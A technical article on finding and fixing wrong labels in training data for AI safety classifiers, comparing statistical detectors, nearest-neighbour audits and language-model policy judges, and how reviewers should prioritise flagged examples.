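A ranking doesn't say where to stop reading. One way to set a cutoff is to assume that the losses come from two overlapping groups, a large one with low losses and a small one with high losses. The input is one loss per example. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the two groups, gives each example a probability of belonging to each, re-estimates the groups' sizes, averages and spreads from those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. The output is each example's probability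 of belonging to the high-loss group:

P(high | loss) = w₂f₂(loss) / [w₁f₁(loss) + w₂f₂(loss)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of examples in the low-loss and high-loss groups, and f₁ and f₂ are the groups' fitted curves. Suppose both curves are normal distributions. The low-loss group has 92% of the examples, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The high-loss group has the other 8%, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An example with a loss of 0.7 then has a 4% probability of belonging to the high-loss group, and one with a loss of 1.0 has a 92% probability. The fitted curves therefore put the cutoff between these two losses, without anyone choosing it by hand.

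Ilin and colleagues also model the training loss to clean synthetic queries. The method assumes that the two groups of losses separate and that the high-loss group consists of errors. Chong and colleagues found overlapping losses, which puts the first assumption in doubt. The second can fail because a two-component mixture divides any set of losses in two, so in a dataset with no wrong labels the high-loss group would contain the hardest correct examples. The 8% estimates the noise rate only if both assumptions hold, which can be checked with the reference sample.

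### Following an example across epochs

Losses from a single epoch can be erratic, so two methods combine measurements from several.

**Area under the margin** averages an example's margin over the training epochs. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the largest logit of any other label, where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the wrong "harmful" label on the frozen-program question has margins of −3.0, −1.6 and +0.3 in three epochs. By the third epoch the model predicts the wrong label, but the average is still −1.4. A correct label might have margins of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.1, with an average of 1.9.

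To set the cutoff, the developer deliberately mislabels some examples, usually by adding a meaningless extra label and assigning it to a random 1/(K + 1) of the data, where K is the number of real labels. These threshold examples have nothing in common, so the model can fit them only by memorizing them, and their margins show the typical range for memorized examples in that run. The method flags any remaining example whose average margin is below the 99th percentile of the threshold examples' average margins. A second run with different threshold examples checks the ones used in the first.

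With only two real labels, a third of the data must be given the meaningless label in each run, which is a lot of data for a safety classifier to lose. The threshold examples also resemble random errors, but a labeler's mistakes about one kind of question are similar to each other. A model therefore fits these mistakes more easily than it fits the threshold examples, and they can end up above the cutoff.

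**Dataset cartography** records the probability of the given label after each epoch, then calculates the mean (called confidence) and the standard deviation (called variability). Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with high variability are ambiguous. The main suspects are those with low confidence and low variability, because the model rejects their labels in epoch after epoch. The probabilities in this table are invented:

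| Example and given label | Probability of the given label, epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe, harmless | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| How forensic chemists identify fuel, harmless | 0.30, 0.55, 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Killing a frozen program, harmful (wrong) | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Evading a chemical supplier's order screening, harmful | 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

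The spread separates the mislabeled frozen-program example from the forensic question, a correctly labeled boundary example, but not from the example in the last row. That example is also correctly labeled, but its category is rare in the training data.

In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) ran this method for ten epochs per dataset and used the median confidence and variability to divide the examples into the three regions. But to decide which examples to remove, they sorted by confidence alone and removed those below the bend in the curve. On their largest dataset the bend was at a confidence of 0.94, so the filter could remove an example even if the model had given its label an average probability of 0.93. It removed 4,558 examples, although only 633 were in the hard-to-learn region.

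### Rare categories and boundary examples

Like the cross-validation filters, a global cutoff on loss removes correctly labeled examples from rare harm categories, which have few training examples, and correctly labeled boundary examples, which resemble texts with the opposite label.

In a dataset of Russian sentences that annotators had marked acceptable or unacceptable, Shevchenko and Bruches used dataset cartography to remove 1,234 examples. Unacceptable sentences are the minority class, but they made up 1,160 (94%) of the removed examples. Shevchenko and Bruches attribute this to greater uncertainty in labeling unacceptable sentences. The model may instead have found the rarer class harder, and we can't tell which explanation is right without a manual check of the removed examples. The classifier trained on the filtered data performed worse than the original.

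Ranking examples by loss within each category reduces the problem. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 fraud prompts and 100 prompts about evading order screening, all labeled harmful, and 3% of the labels in each category are wrong. The model has learned fraud well, so the correct fraud labels have losses below 0.9. Correct labels in the rarer category have losses between 1.0 and 2.6.

| Rule | Fraud: flags (wrong labels among them) | Order screening: flags (wrong labels among them) | Share of all flags that are right |
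|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of at least 1.0 | 25 (25) | 100 (3) | 22% |
| Highest 4% in each category | 40 (28) | 4 (3) | 70% |

If the developer deleted every flagged example, the global rule would remove the entire order-screening category. Ranking within categories would remove one correct example from that category and find three more of the fraud errors.

Flagging a fixed percentage of each category makes sense only if the categories have about the same noise rate. If the labeler got half of the order-screening prompts wrong, flagging 4% would miss nearly all of those errors. Where the reference sample has enough examples from a category, the error rate among them is a better guide to how many to read. A developer can also rank boundary examples separately. A pipeline like HaloGuard's records which harmless prompts it wrote as counterparts to harmful ones, so the developer can compare each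 counterpart's loss with those of other counterparts instead of those of ordinary harmless prompts, such as requests for soup recipes.

### Comparing each label with its neighbors

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Zhu, Wang and colleagues audited data for training harmless language models by looking at the labels of similar texts. Their open-source tool, Docta, uses an existing model to turn each text into an embedding, then finds its nearest neighbors, the k texts with the closest embeddings. The developer doesn't have to train anything.

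The central assumption is that a text and its nearest neighbors have the same *true* label. Any disagreement among their given labels must then come from labeling errors, and the pattern of disagreement reveals the error rates. Let h be the share of texts that are truly harmful, and let a and b be the two error rates defined earlier (harmless texts labeled harmful, and harmful texts labeled harmless). If errors also strike neighbors independently, then:

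- P(a text is labeled harmful) = h(1 − b) + (1 − h)a
- P(a text and one neighbor are both labeled harmful) = h(1 − b)² + (1 − h)a²
- P(a text and two neighbors are all labeled harmful) = h(1 − b)³ + (1 − h)a³

Docta counts how often each pattern occurs and solves for the unknowns. In the earlier invented dataset, with h = 0.30, a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the three probabilities are 28.4%, 24.3% and 21.9%. With perfect labels, all three would be equal. Assuming that labels are right more often than wrong rules out a second solution to the equations, in which the two classes are swapped.

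Zhu and colleagues then score each label by the labels of its neighbors. If s is the share of neighbors with the same label as the text, the score with two possible labels is:

score = s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

A text labeled harmful that has two harmful and eight harmless neighbors scores 0.24, while the same text labeled harmless would score 0.97. Docta sorts the texts within each given label by score and flags the lowest, with the number flagged set by the estimated error rates. In the invented dataset, 14 of the 284 texts labeled harmful are mislabeled, so Docta would flag the 14 with the lowest scores.

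### What Zhu and colleagues found

Zhu and colleagues applied Docta to 11 datasets and detected wrong labels at an average rate of 6.16%. Seven of the datasets use the same collection of about two million online comments, Civil Comments, and each labels a different kind of toxicity. The other four contain conversations with AI assistants. People made the original judgments in nearly all of this data, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a language model's labels are wrong.

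| Dataset | Labels detected as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments, seven labels | 2.22% to 5.74% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% |

The two highest rates are largely due to how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. Each record in Anthropic Harmless marks which of two conversations is *less* harmful. They split the pairs and labeled the less harmful conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful or neither was. They also cut the Red-Team conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One exchange labeled harmful contains only a request for help with a plan and an offer to help. Without these two datasets, the average rate is about 4.5%.

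The 6.16% is also closer to the share of labels flagged than to the share that are wrong, because Zhu and colleagues describe the detected errors as "not fully verified by human annotators". Some of their examples are convincing. In one BeaverTails conversation labeled unsafe, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, and the assistant answers that there is no legal way to do it. Docta changes the label to safe, which is right if the policy bases the label on the assistant's reply.

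Docta changed fewer labels in BeaverTails than its estimated error rates imply. It estimated that a was 15.4% and b was 11.1%, which puts the overall noise rate between those figures, but it changed only 6.96% of the labels. After the changes, the estimates fell to 8.2% and 7.0%. Zhu and colleagues take the remaining error as a sign that the tool is cautious. It could also mean that some neighbors have different true labels, in which case the equations count correct labels as noise.

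To measure the benefit, Zhu and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2, two small language models, on the original and the corrected labels. On BeaverTails, BERT's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1%, but each version was tested on labels from the same source as its training labels. Docta makes an example's label agree with those of its neighbors, which makes the label easier to predict whether or not it is right. A fairer test used only examples whose labels Docta had not changed. On those, BERT's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.1%, and across both models the gains on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF were between 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points. Gains were much larger for rare kinds of toxicity such as threats, where BERT's F1 score rose from 37.6 to 51.0. This test leaves out every disputed example, so it doesn't measure whether the corrections were right.

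HaloGuard's pairs violate by design the assumption that neighbors share a label, because each prompt's harmful or harmless counterpart is likely to be among its nearest neighbors. Near-copies cause the same problem as in cross-validation, because all the neighbors of a mislabeled paraphrase may be other paraphrases with the same wrong label. Excluding texts derived from the same seed removes the near-copies and, if a pair counts as one family, the counterpart, but it doesn't expose errors that the labeler makes consistently.

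As in cross-validation, the embeddings should come from a model that hasn't trained on the labels under review. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* uses the trained image classifier's features to find each image's ten nearest neighbors and takes a vote among their labels. With 39.4% of labels wrong, the vote disagreed with 45.0% of them after two epochs of training and only 9.0% after 40, because the classifier had memorized the wrong labels and moved the mislabeled images next to others with the same label.

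### Head-to-head comparisons

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, built a benchmark that compares four detectors on images, text, tables and time series. The detectors are area under the margin, confident learning, SimiFeat (the neighbor method on which Docta builds) and CINCER, which looks for suspicious labels in a similar way to area under the margin and also finds training examples that conflict with them. The researchers switched 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels under several kinds of noise and ran 2,400 experiments. SimiFeat detected the switched labels best overall, with CINCER close behind, and confident learning came last. On a dataset of hateful tweets, the average scores were:

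| Type of noise | Area under the margin | CINCER | Confident learning | SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 75.3 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 77.7 |
| Class-conditional | 69.2 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 70.2 |
| Instance-dependent | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.4 | 73.2 |

These scores are less impressive than they look because they are weighted F1 scores, in which correct labels count in proportion to their number, so a detector can do well by leaving most labels alone. A detector that never flagged anything would average 75.8 at these three noise rates, only two points below SimiFeat's winning score on the tweets. Under symmetric noise, area under the margin scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on nearly every dataset, as it would if it flagged almost nothing.

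Confident learning's low scores probably reflect many false flags from weak classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark's classifiers reached an F1 score of only 74.3 without added label noise, and confident learning scored about 46 under symmetric noise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* ran confident learning on the same images with a stronger pretrained model, and 92% to 97% of its flags were correct. Goswami and colleagues also avoided extensive tuning, because a developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong would have nothing to tune against. Their ranking is a reason for caution about using confident learning with a poor model, but it shouldn't deter a developer who has a good one.

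The same preprint compares loss with confident learning in 11 image settings, removing either the examples with the highest loss in a fully trained model or the ones confident learning flagged, then retraining. About 75% of the examples removed by loss were mislabeled, compared with 85% for confident learning. Average test accuracy after retraining was 85.8% with loss and 90.3% with confident learning. The loss came from a model that had already memorized its labels, so loss from an early checkpoint should work better.

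Both methods did worse when errors followed a pattern. In one test on CIFAR-100, 40% of the labels in every class were changed to one particular similar class. The AUC was 0.590 for the final model's loss and 0.691 for confident learning. On human labels for the same dataset, with the same share wrong but no fixed pattern, the AUCs were 0.799 and 0.925. A language model that keeps confusing one kind of text with another makes errors more like those in the first test.

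In May 2026, Shevchenko and Bruches compared confident learning with dataset cartography on Russian text. They fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on three datasets, removed the examples flagged by confident learning (with four folds) or dataset cartography, and trained again. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. The scores are macro F1, which gives every class equal weight:

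| Dataset (training examples) | No removal | Confident learning: share removed, score | Same number at random | Cartography: share removed, score | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123) | 0.935 | 3.8%, 0.932 | 0.933 | 9.3%, 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Acceptable sentences (8,524) | 0.664 | 18.4%, 0.626 | 0.610 | 14.5%, 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Whether one text implies another (2,337) | 0.644 | 35.5%, 0.658 | 0.523 | 11.0%, 0.644 | 0.585 |

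Removal improved the classifier in only one of the six cases, when confident learning was used on the smallest dataset. That dataset has about 290 test examples, so the gain of 0.013 is roughly four more correct answers in a single training run. On the forum posts, confident learning scored 0.0005 lower than random removal, although Shevchenko and Bruches conclude that both methods beat random removal on every dataset.

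The larger gaps on the other two datasets suggest that the flagged examples were less useful for training than average. They don't show that the labels were wrong, because nobody reread the examples. Deleting hard but correctly labeled examples could also hurt the model less than deleting random ones, especially when a small model has only 2,337 examples to learn from.

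## Re-reading examples against the policy to catch consistent labeler errors

Suppose a policy allows historical accounts of poisonings, but the labeler marked all 400 of them in a 10,000-example dataset as harmful. As with the sarin questions, the models in cross-validation learn the mistake and flag none of the errors. Confident learning, training loss and nearest neighbors miss them too.

The problem is worse when the labeler gets a few of these accounts right. If the policy allows all 400 accounts but the labeler marks 380 harmful and 20 harmless, the models will probably predict "harmful" for all of them, and the flags will fall on the 20 correct labels. A developer who deletes the flagged examples then removes the only evidence in the dataset that the policy allows such accounts.

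These methods compare labels with other labels, but the exception for history appears only in the policy. Finding the error therefore requires reading examples against the policy. People can check a sample this way, and a language model can check much more of the data.

### An audit that read every page

The clearest measurement of this failure comes from *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an October 2026 audit of a document classification dataset. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation archives, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories. For the audit, seven students spent about two years comparing every page with written criteria for its assigned category. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" along with a sample of the "yes" answers. About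 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

Many of the errors repeated the same few mistakes. Of the 3,878 pages that the reviewers moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 they moved out of "invoice", 87% belonged in "budget". The error rate was 31% for letters and 1.5% for resumes.

The auditors then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models trained on the original labels of the training pages. Depending on the model, it found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the labels that the review had marked wrong or unsure. Between 40% and 57% of its flags were right. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors, presumably because it had learned the labelers' habits best. For letters, 31% of the test labels were wrong or unsure, and the method found only 12% of those.

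Some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online. Most of these are labeled "advertisement", although none is an advertisement. The test set has 54 such pages, 11 of which have some other label. All 45 classifiers that the auditors trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. Comparing predictions with labels would therefore flag only those 11 and miss the 43 wrongly labeled "advertisement".

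Near-copies don't seem to be the main cause of the shortfall, though 35% of the test pages have one in the training data. Confident learning found few errors among letters, where only 12% of pages have near-copies, but found 36% of the errors among specifications, where 82% do. Pages that fit no category don't explain the shortfall either, because the method did about as badly on errors that the reviewers could correct. Such pages have no obvious counterpart in harmful-or-harmless data.

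The auditors wrote their criteria after looking at the pages, so some of the "errors" they counted are labels that follow a different convention. For example, they assigned scanned checks to "budget" because checks were more common in that category than in "invoice". A developer who wrote the policy before labeling has less of this problem.

The audit also gives a reason to read similar examples together. An earlier sample of 16,000 pages gave an error rate of 8.1%, but the full review found 9.0% on the same part of the data, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. One possible cause is that reviewers noticed some patterns, such as press releases split between two categories, only after seeing many pages of each.

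### How language models label the word "you"

People assigned the original labels in RVL-CDIP. Language models make consistent errors of their own, and Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, traced one of them largely to a single word. They compared models' labels with crowd workers' votes on 1.25 million comments posted under news articles, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the raters, with the same definitions. This table covers comments that the crowd considered non-toxic:

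| Labeler | Called toxic when the comment has no "you" | Called toxic when it has four or more |
|---|---|---|
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

The count includes related words such as "your". Haiku labeled a comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when it recommended that "they" read it.

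Comments that say "you" might also be ruder, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Replacing "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic replies lowered the share that Haiku labeled toxic from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other replies raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. Among comments in which no rater had seen any toxicity, insult or similar problem, Haiku labeled 8.3% toxic when they had no "you" and 42.9% when they had four or more.

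Yue and Vance studied how such labels distort research findings, not how they affect a classifier. But if a developer trained a classifier on Haiku's labels, most training comments with four or more uses of "you" would be labeled toxic, and the classifier could learn to treat direct address as a sign of toxicity. Cross-validation would then tend to flag Haiku's correct non-toxic labels on such comments as errors.

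Overall agreement with people doesn't reveal the problem. People say "you" more often deeper in a reply thread, so Haiku's labels make toxicity appear to rise with reply depth, while the crowd's labels show a slight fall. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but toxicity still rose with depth under Haiku's labels and fell under Gemma's.

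Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Safety classifiers mostly process chatbot conversations, so this error may be rare in their training data. The study is still good evidence that a labeler can have the right definition in its prompt and consistently misapply it.

### How a policy judge works

A policy judge is a language model that reads an example together with the policy text and decides which label the policy implies. It doesn't learn from the dataset's labels, so it can dispute an error that the labeler made every time. A developer can set it up as follows:

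1. Give the judge the relevant clause with all its exceptions.
2. Leave out the given label and anything that would reveal it, such as the instruction that produced the text.
3. Ask the judge to quote the clause that decides the case and then to answer "harmful", "harmless" or "undecided".
4. Repeat the question with altered wording, such as a different order of the possible answers.
5. Compare the verdicts with the given label and flag the example if they differ.

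For the question "A Victorian nurse poisoned several patients with arsenic. How did doctors find out?", the judge should quote the exception for historical accounts and answer "harmless", which contradicts the label. If the question were how the nurse avoided suspicion for so long, the judge might answer "undecided", because the exception may not specify whether it covers methods of concealment. The policy's owner would then have to decide whether it does.

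Choosing which policy clause to give the judge can introduce errors. A judge given the rule on poisons without the exception for history will make the same mistake as the labeler. If the pipeline looks up the clause by the example's recorded category, a wrong category leads to the wrong clause. The policy behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has 2,940 subcategories, too many to describe fully in every prompt, but each prompt should at least include both the harmful and the harmless clauses on the example's topic.

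Hiding the label from the judge matters for the same reason as hiding it from human reviewers. The RVL-CDIP reviewers always knew the label, because they were checking whether a page met the criteria for its assigned category. With only two labels, the judge can decide which one fits without knowing which one the example has.

Asking for an exact quotation lets software check that the clause exists in the policy and sort the flags by clause later. The benefit of long reasoning before the verdict is less certain. *Protect* compared two versions of a classifier for text, images and audio, one trained to write out its reasoning before the label and one trained to give only the label. The reasoning version was worse at identifying violations in all four safety categories, and the paper suggests that it sometimes overthought the case. This was a small model trained for the task, so a large judge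 may behave differently. A developer can try both prompts on the reference sample.

Repeating the question shows whether a verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can be wrong. Nahum and colleagues gave four models the same task with four different prompts. GPT-4's answers agreed across prompts with a kappa of 0.71. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, reached only 0.22, so many of its verdicts depended on the wording. Agreement among the four models was 0.52. For a strong judge, adding a second model would therefore probably provide more information than rewording the prompt. As with their other results, only the general pattern is likely to carry over to current safety data.

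The second model, or the only one if just one is used, should come from a different family than the generator, so that it is less likely to misread the same clauses. With public datasets, the judge may also have seen the labels during training, and Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized them would tend to repeat the errors.

A developer can also test the judge on pairs of texts before using it. The two prompts in a HaloGuard pair should get opposite verdicts, and a judge that gives them the same verdict is probably reacting to vocabulary. Edits like those of Yue and Vance change a word that doesn't matter under the policy, so the verdict should stay the same. If it changes, the judge is using a rule that isn't in the policy.

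### How many of the judge's flags are right

Even an accurate judge can produce more false flags than true ones, because most labels in a usable dataset are correct. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. It then flags 400 wrong labels and 475 correct ones, so 46% of its flags are right.

In the notation used for reviewer errors, with θ for the noise rate, r for the share of wrong labels caught and f for the share of correct labels disputed, the share of flags that are right is:

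rθ / [rθ + f(1 − θ)]

The result depends heavily on the noise rate and on f:

| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Correct labels disputed | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 650 | 160 (25%) |
| 500 | 5% | 875 | 400 (46%) |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,250 | 800 (64%) |
| 500 | 1% | 495 | 400 (81%) |

A developer who automatically reversed all 875 disputed labels in the main example would correct 400 errors and create 475 new ones. The dataset would end up with 575 wrong labels instead of 500.

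Real figures can be close to this. In the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues checked, between 28% and 62% of the disputed labels were wrong, for a combined figure of about 46%. For each example, they averaged the probabilities from all the models and prompts and used the average as the group's confidence. When the group's confidence in a different label was above 95%, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Such a cutoff leaves out errors where the confidence is lower. Adding models and prompts to the group also raised the F1 score for error detection.

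Consistent errors are easier to confirm than these percentages suggest, because they occur in groups. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrong labels are the poisoning accounts. The judge disputes 320 of them, or 80%, but only 555 of the other 9,600 examples, or about 6%. Sorting the flags by the clause the judge quoted would make the exception for history stand out. A reviewer could read 20 of the disputed accounts, confirm that the labeler had missed the exception, and then check the remaining accounts for the same error, including the 80 that the judge didn't dispute. The reviewer could also tell from those 20 accounts if the judge had misread the clause instead.

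Outside that group, only 80 of the 555 flags (14%) are right. Reviewers who read all 875 flags in random order would spend much of their time on correct labels and might not notice that most of the errors share a cause.

Consistent errors affect whole groups of examples, so the judge can find some of them without reading the entire dataset. Reading 20 examples from each of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories would take 58,800 examples, less than 5% of its corpus. A judge with the accuracy assumed here would dispute about 16 of the 20 in a subcategory where every label was wrong, and about one of the 20 where every label was right. Sampling would miss errors that affect a small part of a subcategory, and errors spread across many subcategories, like those involving "you", would be hard to see.

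### Model judges in published pipelines

Developers of safety classifiers already use models to recheck labels at scale but have published little about how often the models are right. *Protect* (2025) reviewed public safety datasets by hand and concluded that many labels depended on keywords instead of context. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate reasoning, an explanation and a new label for each text and image. Gemini's labels differed from 20.9% of the 48,218 original text labels and 20.3% of the 17,004 original image labels.

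In the text data, 9,738 of the 10,079 disputes were about examples marked as violations that Gemini labeled acceptable. This pattern would be expected if the original labels were triggered by keywords, but also if Gemini were more permissive than the people who made the datasets. The developers checked samples of the changes over several rounds, but the paper's main text doesn't report what share they judged correct.

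The 21% figure refers to disputes. The developers changed far fewer image labels, at most 1,353 (8%), because they kept every image label that marked a violation. For text, they allowed changes in both directions, and they copied the text labels to audio versions of the same examples.

The relabeling also covered test examples, since the totals equal the training and test sets combined. A classifier trained on Gemini's labels was therefore scored largely against Gemini's labels. On toxic text, its F1 score for violations was 14 points higher than that of WildGuard, an older open classifier, but some of that lead may come from learning Gemini's labeling tendencies. The main results don't include a classifier trained on the original labels, which would have helped to separate this effect from real improvement.

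In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) relabeled public examples with an open-source language model and dropped those where its label disagreed with the dataset's. Their classifier's 54.1 million training samples come mostly from public datasets. The main results don't report how many examples this filter removed. They include separate tests of the added synthetic data, the fine-tuning method and the merging of several trained models, but none of the filter, so the classifier's high benchmark scores can't be credited to it.

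Dropping disputed examples can make a consistent error worse. Suppose a public dataset has 400 historical accounts of poisonings, 300 wrongly labeled harmful and 100 correctly labeled harmless. If the filtering model also fails to apply the exception for history, it classifies the 100 correctly labeled accounts as harmful, and the filter removes them. Only wrong labels on the subject remain, and because they all agree, the dataset could look improved.

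A single filtering model may also be a poor fit for data collected under several policies. *Shieldstral* pairs each dataset with its own instructions, some strict and some lenient, so that the classifier learns what counts as harmful in each dataset. A filtering model that applied one general idea of harm to all of them would tend to remove the examples that show how their standards differ.

*Protect* keeps all the image labels that mark violations, and *Shieldstral* filters its image data more strictly when the label is harmless, because violations are rare. These rules help keep scarce harmful examples, but they also help keep harmless images wrongly labeled harmful. Training on those could make the classifier block acceptable images more often.

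Checks can also run while the data is being made. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a loop of generating, auditing and regenerating data, with controls on length, the mix of sources, the direction of intent and refusals. The check on the direction of intent is the closest to a policy judge, because it concerns what the writer of the prompt wants. If a supposedly harmless prompt asks for something harmful, relabeling it would leave its harmful partner without a counterpart, whereas writing a new harmless prompt keeps the pair intact. However, an overcautious check could replace difficult but correctly labeled prompts with easier ones, removing the examples the classifier most needs.

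Developers who train on written explanations, as *Protect* does, can also check a label by asking a model to justify it from the policy. If the model can't find a clause that fits, the label is worth rechecking. A successful justification is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because a fluent model can often write a plausible argument for either label.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

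A judge from a different company can repeat the labeler's error. Yue and Vance tested seven models from six developers, with each model set to flag as many comments as the crowd did. Every model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more uses of "you" at least 3.3 times as often as those with none, and one flagged them 5.1 times as often. For a single crowd rater, the ratio was about 1.7. A vote among the seven models would probably have the same bias.

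When Haiku was also given the comment that a reply was answering, its labels showed an even larger false rise in toxicity with depth. Changing the pronouns in both comments removed only about a quarter of the effect in replies where at least one of the two comments addressed someone, so "you" was no longer the main cause there.

In the poisoning example, a judge that overlooked the exception for history would flag none of the 400 mislabeled accounts. It would still flag 80 of the other 100 errors, along with 475 correct labels. Reviewers who read all 555 flagged examples would confirm the 80 errors and might conclude that less than 1% of the dataset was mislabeled, when the true rate was 5%.

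A random reference sample of 400 examples would expose this. Reviewers should find about 20 wrong labels, about 16 of them on poisoning accounts. The judge would have disputed only about three of the 20, so the developer would see that it misses most errors and that most of the missed errors have the same subject. A random sample can miss rarer errors, so it also helps to read some examples from each important exception in the policy, even where the judge flagged none.

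Comparing several models helps when their biases differ in strength. All seven models in the study gave too much weight to "you", but this affected the apparent rise in toxicity less in most of the open models than in the two Claude models. Comments on which the models disagree are good candidates for human review, because at least one model must be wrong about each. Comparison doesn't reveal the comments on which all the models make the same mistake.

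Measuring the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct for a blind spot. When Yue and Vance applied a standard correction for a labeler's error rates to Haiku's labels, the false rise in toxicity more than doubled. The correction assumes that error rates are the same for all comments, but Haiku made more mistakes on comments deeper in a thread. They got better results by using the model's scores to choose which comments people should label, then using the human labels to correct the estimate. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's labels had shown.

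### Combining the judge with statistical flags

A judge and a statistical method such as cross-validation find different errors, so a developer can learn more from both than from either one. Suppose again that 400 of the 500 wrong labels are the poisoning accounts and the other 100 are scattered. Cross-validation finds 80 of the scattered errors, none of the poisoning errors, and disputes 5% of the correct labels. The judge catches 80% of both kinds of error and also disputes 5% of the correct labels. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the dataset divides like this:

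| Flagged by | Examples | Wrong labels among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 88 | 64 | 73% |
| The judge only | 787 | 336 | 43% |
| Cross-validation only | 467 | 16 | 3% |
| Neither | 8,658 | 84 | 1% |

Keeping only the examples that both methods flag gives the most reliable list, but it leaves out every poisoning account. Running the judge only on examples that cross-validation has flagged would save a lot of computing, but it leaves them out too. To find consistent errors, the judge has to read examples that the statistical methods do not flag.

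Reviewers can start with the 88 examples that both methods flagged. The 787 that only the judge flagged are easier to review when sorted by clause, since 320 of them are poisoning accounts and reading a few would reveal the pattern. The 467 that only cross-validation flagged can wait because they contain few errors in this case. That would change with a weaker judge, or with a policy whose clauses are hard to apply from the text alone.

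It is optimistic to assume that the two methods make mistakes independently, because a boundary example can confuse both. If the judge disputed a quarter of the correct labels that cross-validation had flagged, instead of 5%, only about 35% of the shared flags would be real labeling errors. A forensic question that uses arson vocabulary could easily be among the false flags.

The developer can use the reference sample to find out which of these situations applies, by counting how many of its examples fall in each row of the table and how many of those are wrong, although a sample of 400 may have only three or four examples in the first row. Reading some examples that neither method flagged can also help. In this dataset, 300 of them would contain about three wrong labels, and if two of the three were poisoning accounts, the developer would have another reason to look at that exception.

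## Reviewing flagged examples and deciding to remove, relabel or keep them

A policy judge has flagged 875 of 10,000 examples, and 400 of the flags are right, but the developer doesn't yet know which ones. At two minutes per example, one person could read all 875 in about 29 hours. In a corpus the size of HaloGuard's, the same flag rate would produce about 110,000 flags, which would take one person nearly two working years to read. A developer with that much data needs to decide which flags to review first and what to do by default with those nobody reads.

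### Ordering the queue

The simplest order is to review the labels most likely to be wrong first. The developer can estimate the probability that a label is wrong by grouping the flagged examples into bands by detector score, reading a few dozen from each band and counting the errors. This step is needed because the detector's score is not itself that probability.

Equally likely errors can still do different amounts of damage. The expected cost of skipping a flag is roughly the probability that the label is wrong, times the cost of one such error, times the number of records that carry the same copied label. The figures in this table are invented:

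| Example and given label | Probability of error | Cost of one error | Copies | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors discovered a nurse's poisonings, harmful | 0.45 | 1 | 47 | 21.2 |
| Recognizing arson and the methods investigators miss, harmless | 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Killing a frozen program, harmful | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| How forensic chemists identify fuel, harmless | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

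The nurse question comes first here because 46 translations of it have the same label. Sorting by probability alone would put the frozen program first. The 47 copies probably do less than 47 times the damage of one, since they are mostly redundant, but the question would still come first even if they counted as only six.

Labeling a harmful prompt harmless teaches the classifier to let such requests through, while the opposite error teaches it to block ordinary users. If the first error does 4 units of damage, the second does 1, and reviewing an example takes effort equivalent to 0.4 units, then an example without copies is worth reviewing when its "harmless" label has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, or its "harmful" label at least a 40% chance. This four-to-one ratio might suit a chemical-weapons classifier. For a homework helper that sees almost no attacks, blocking harmless questions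 could do more damage, and the two cutoffs might swap.

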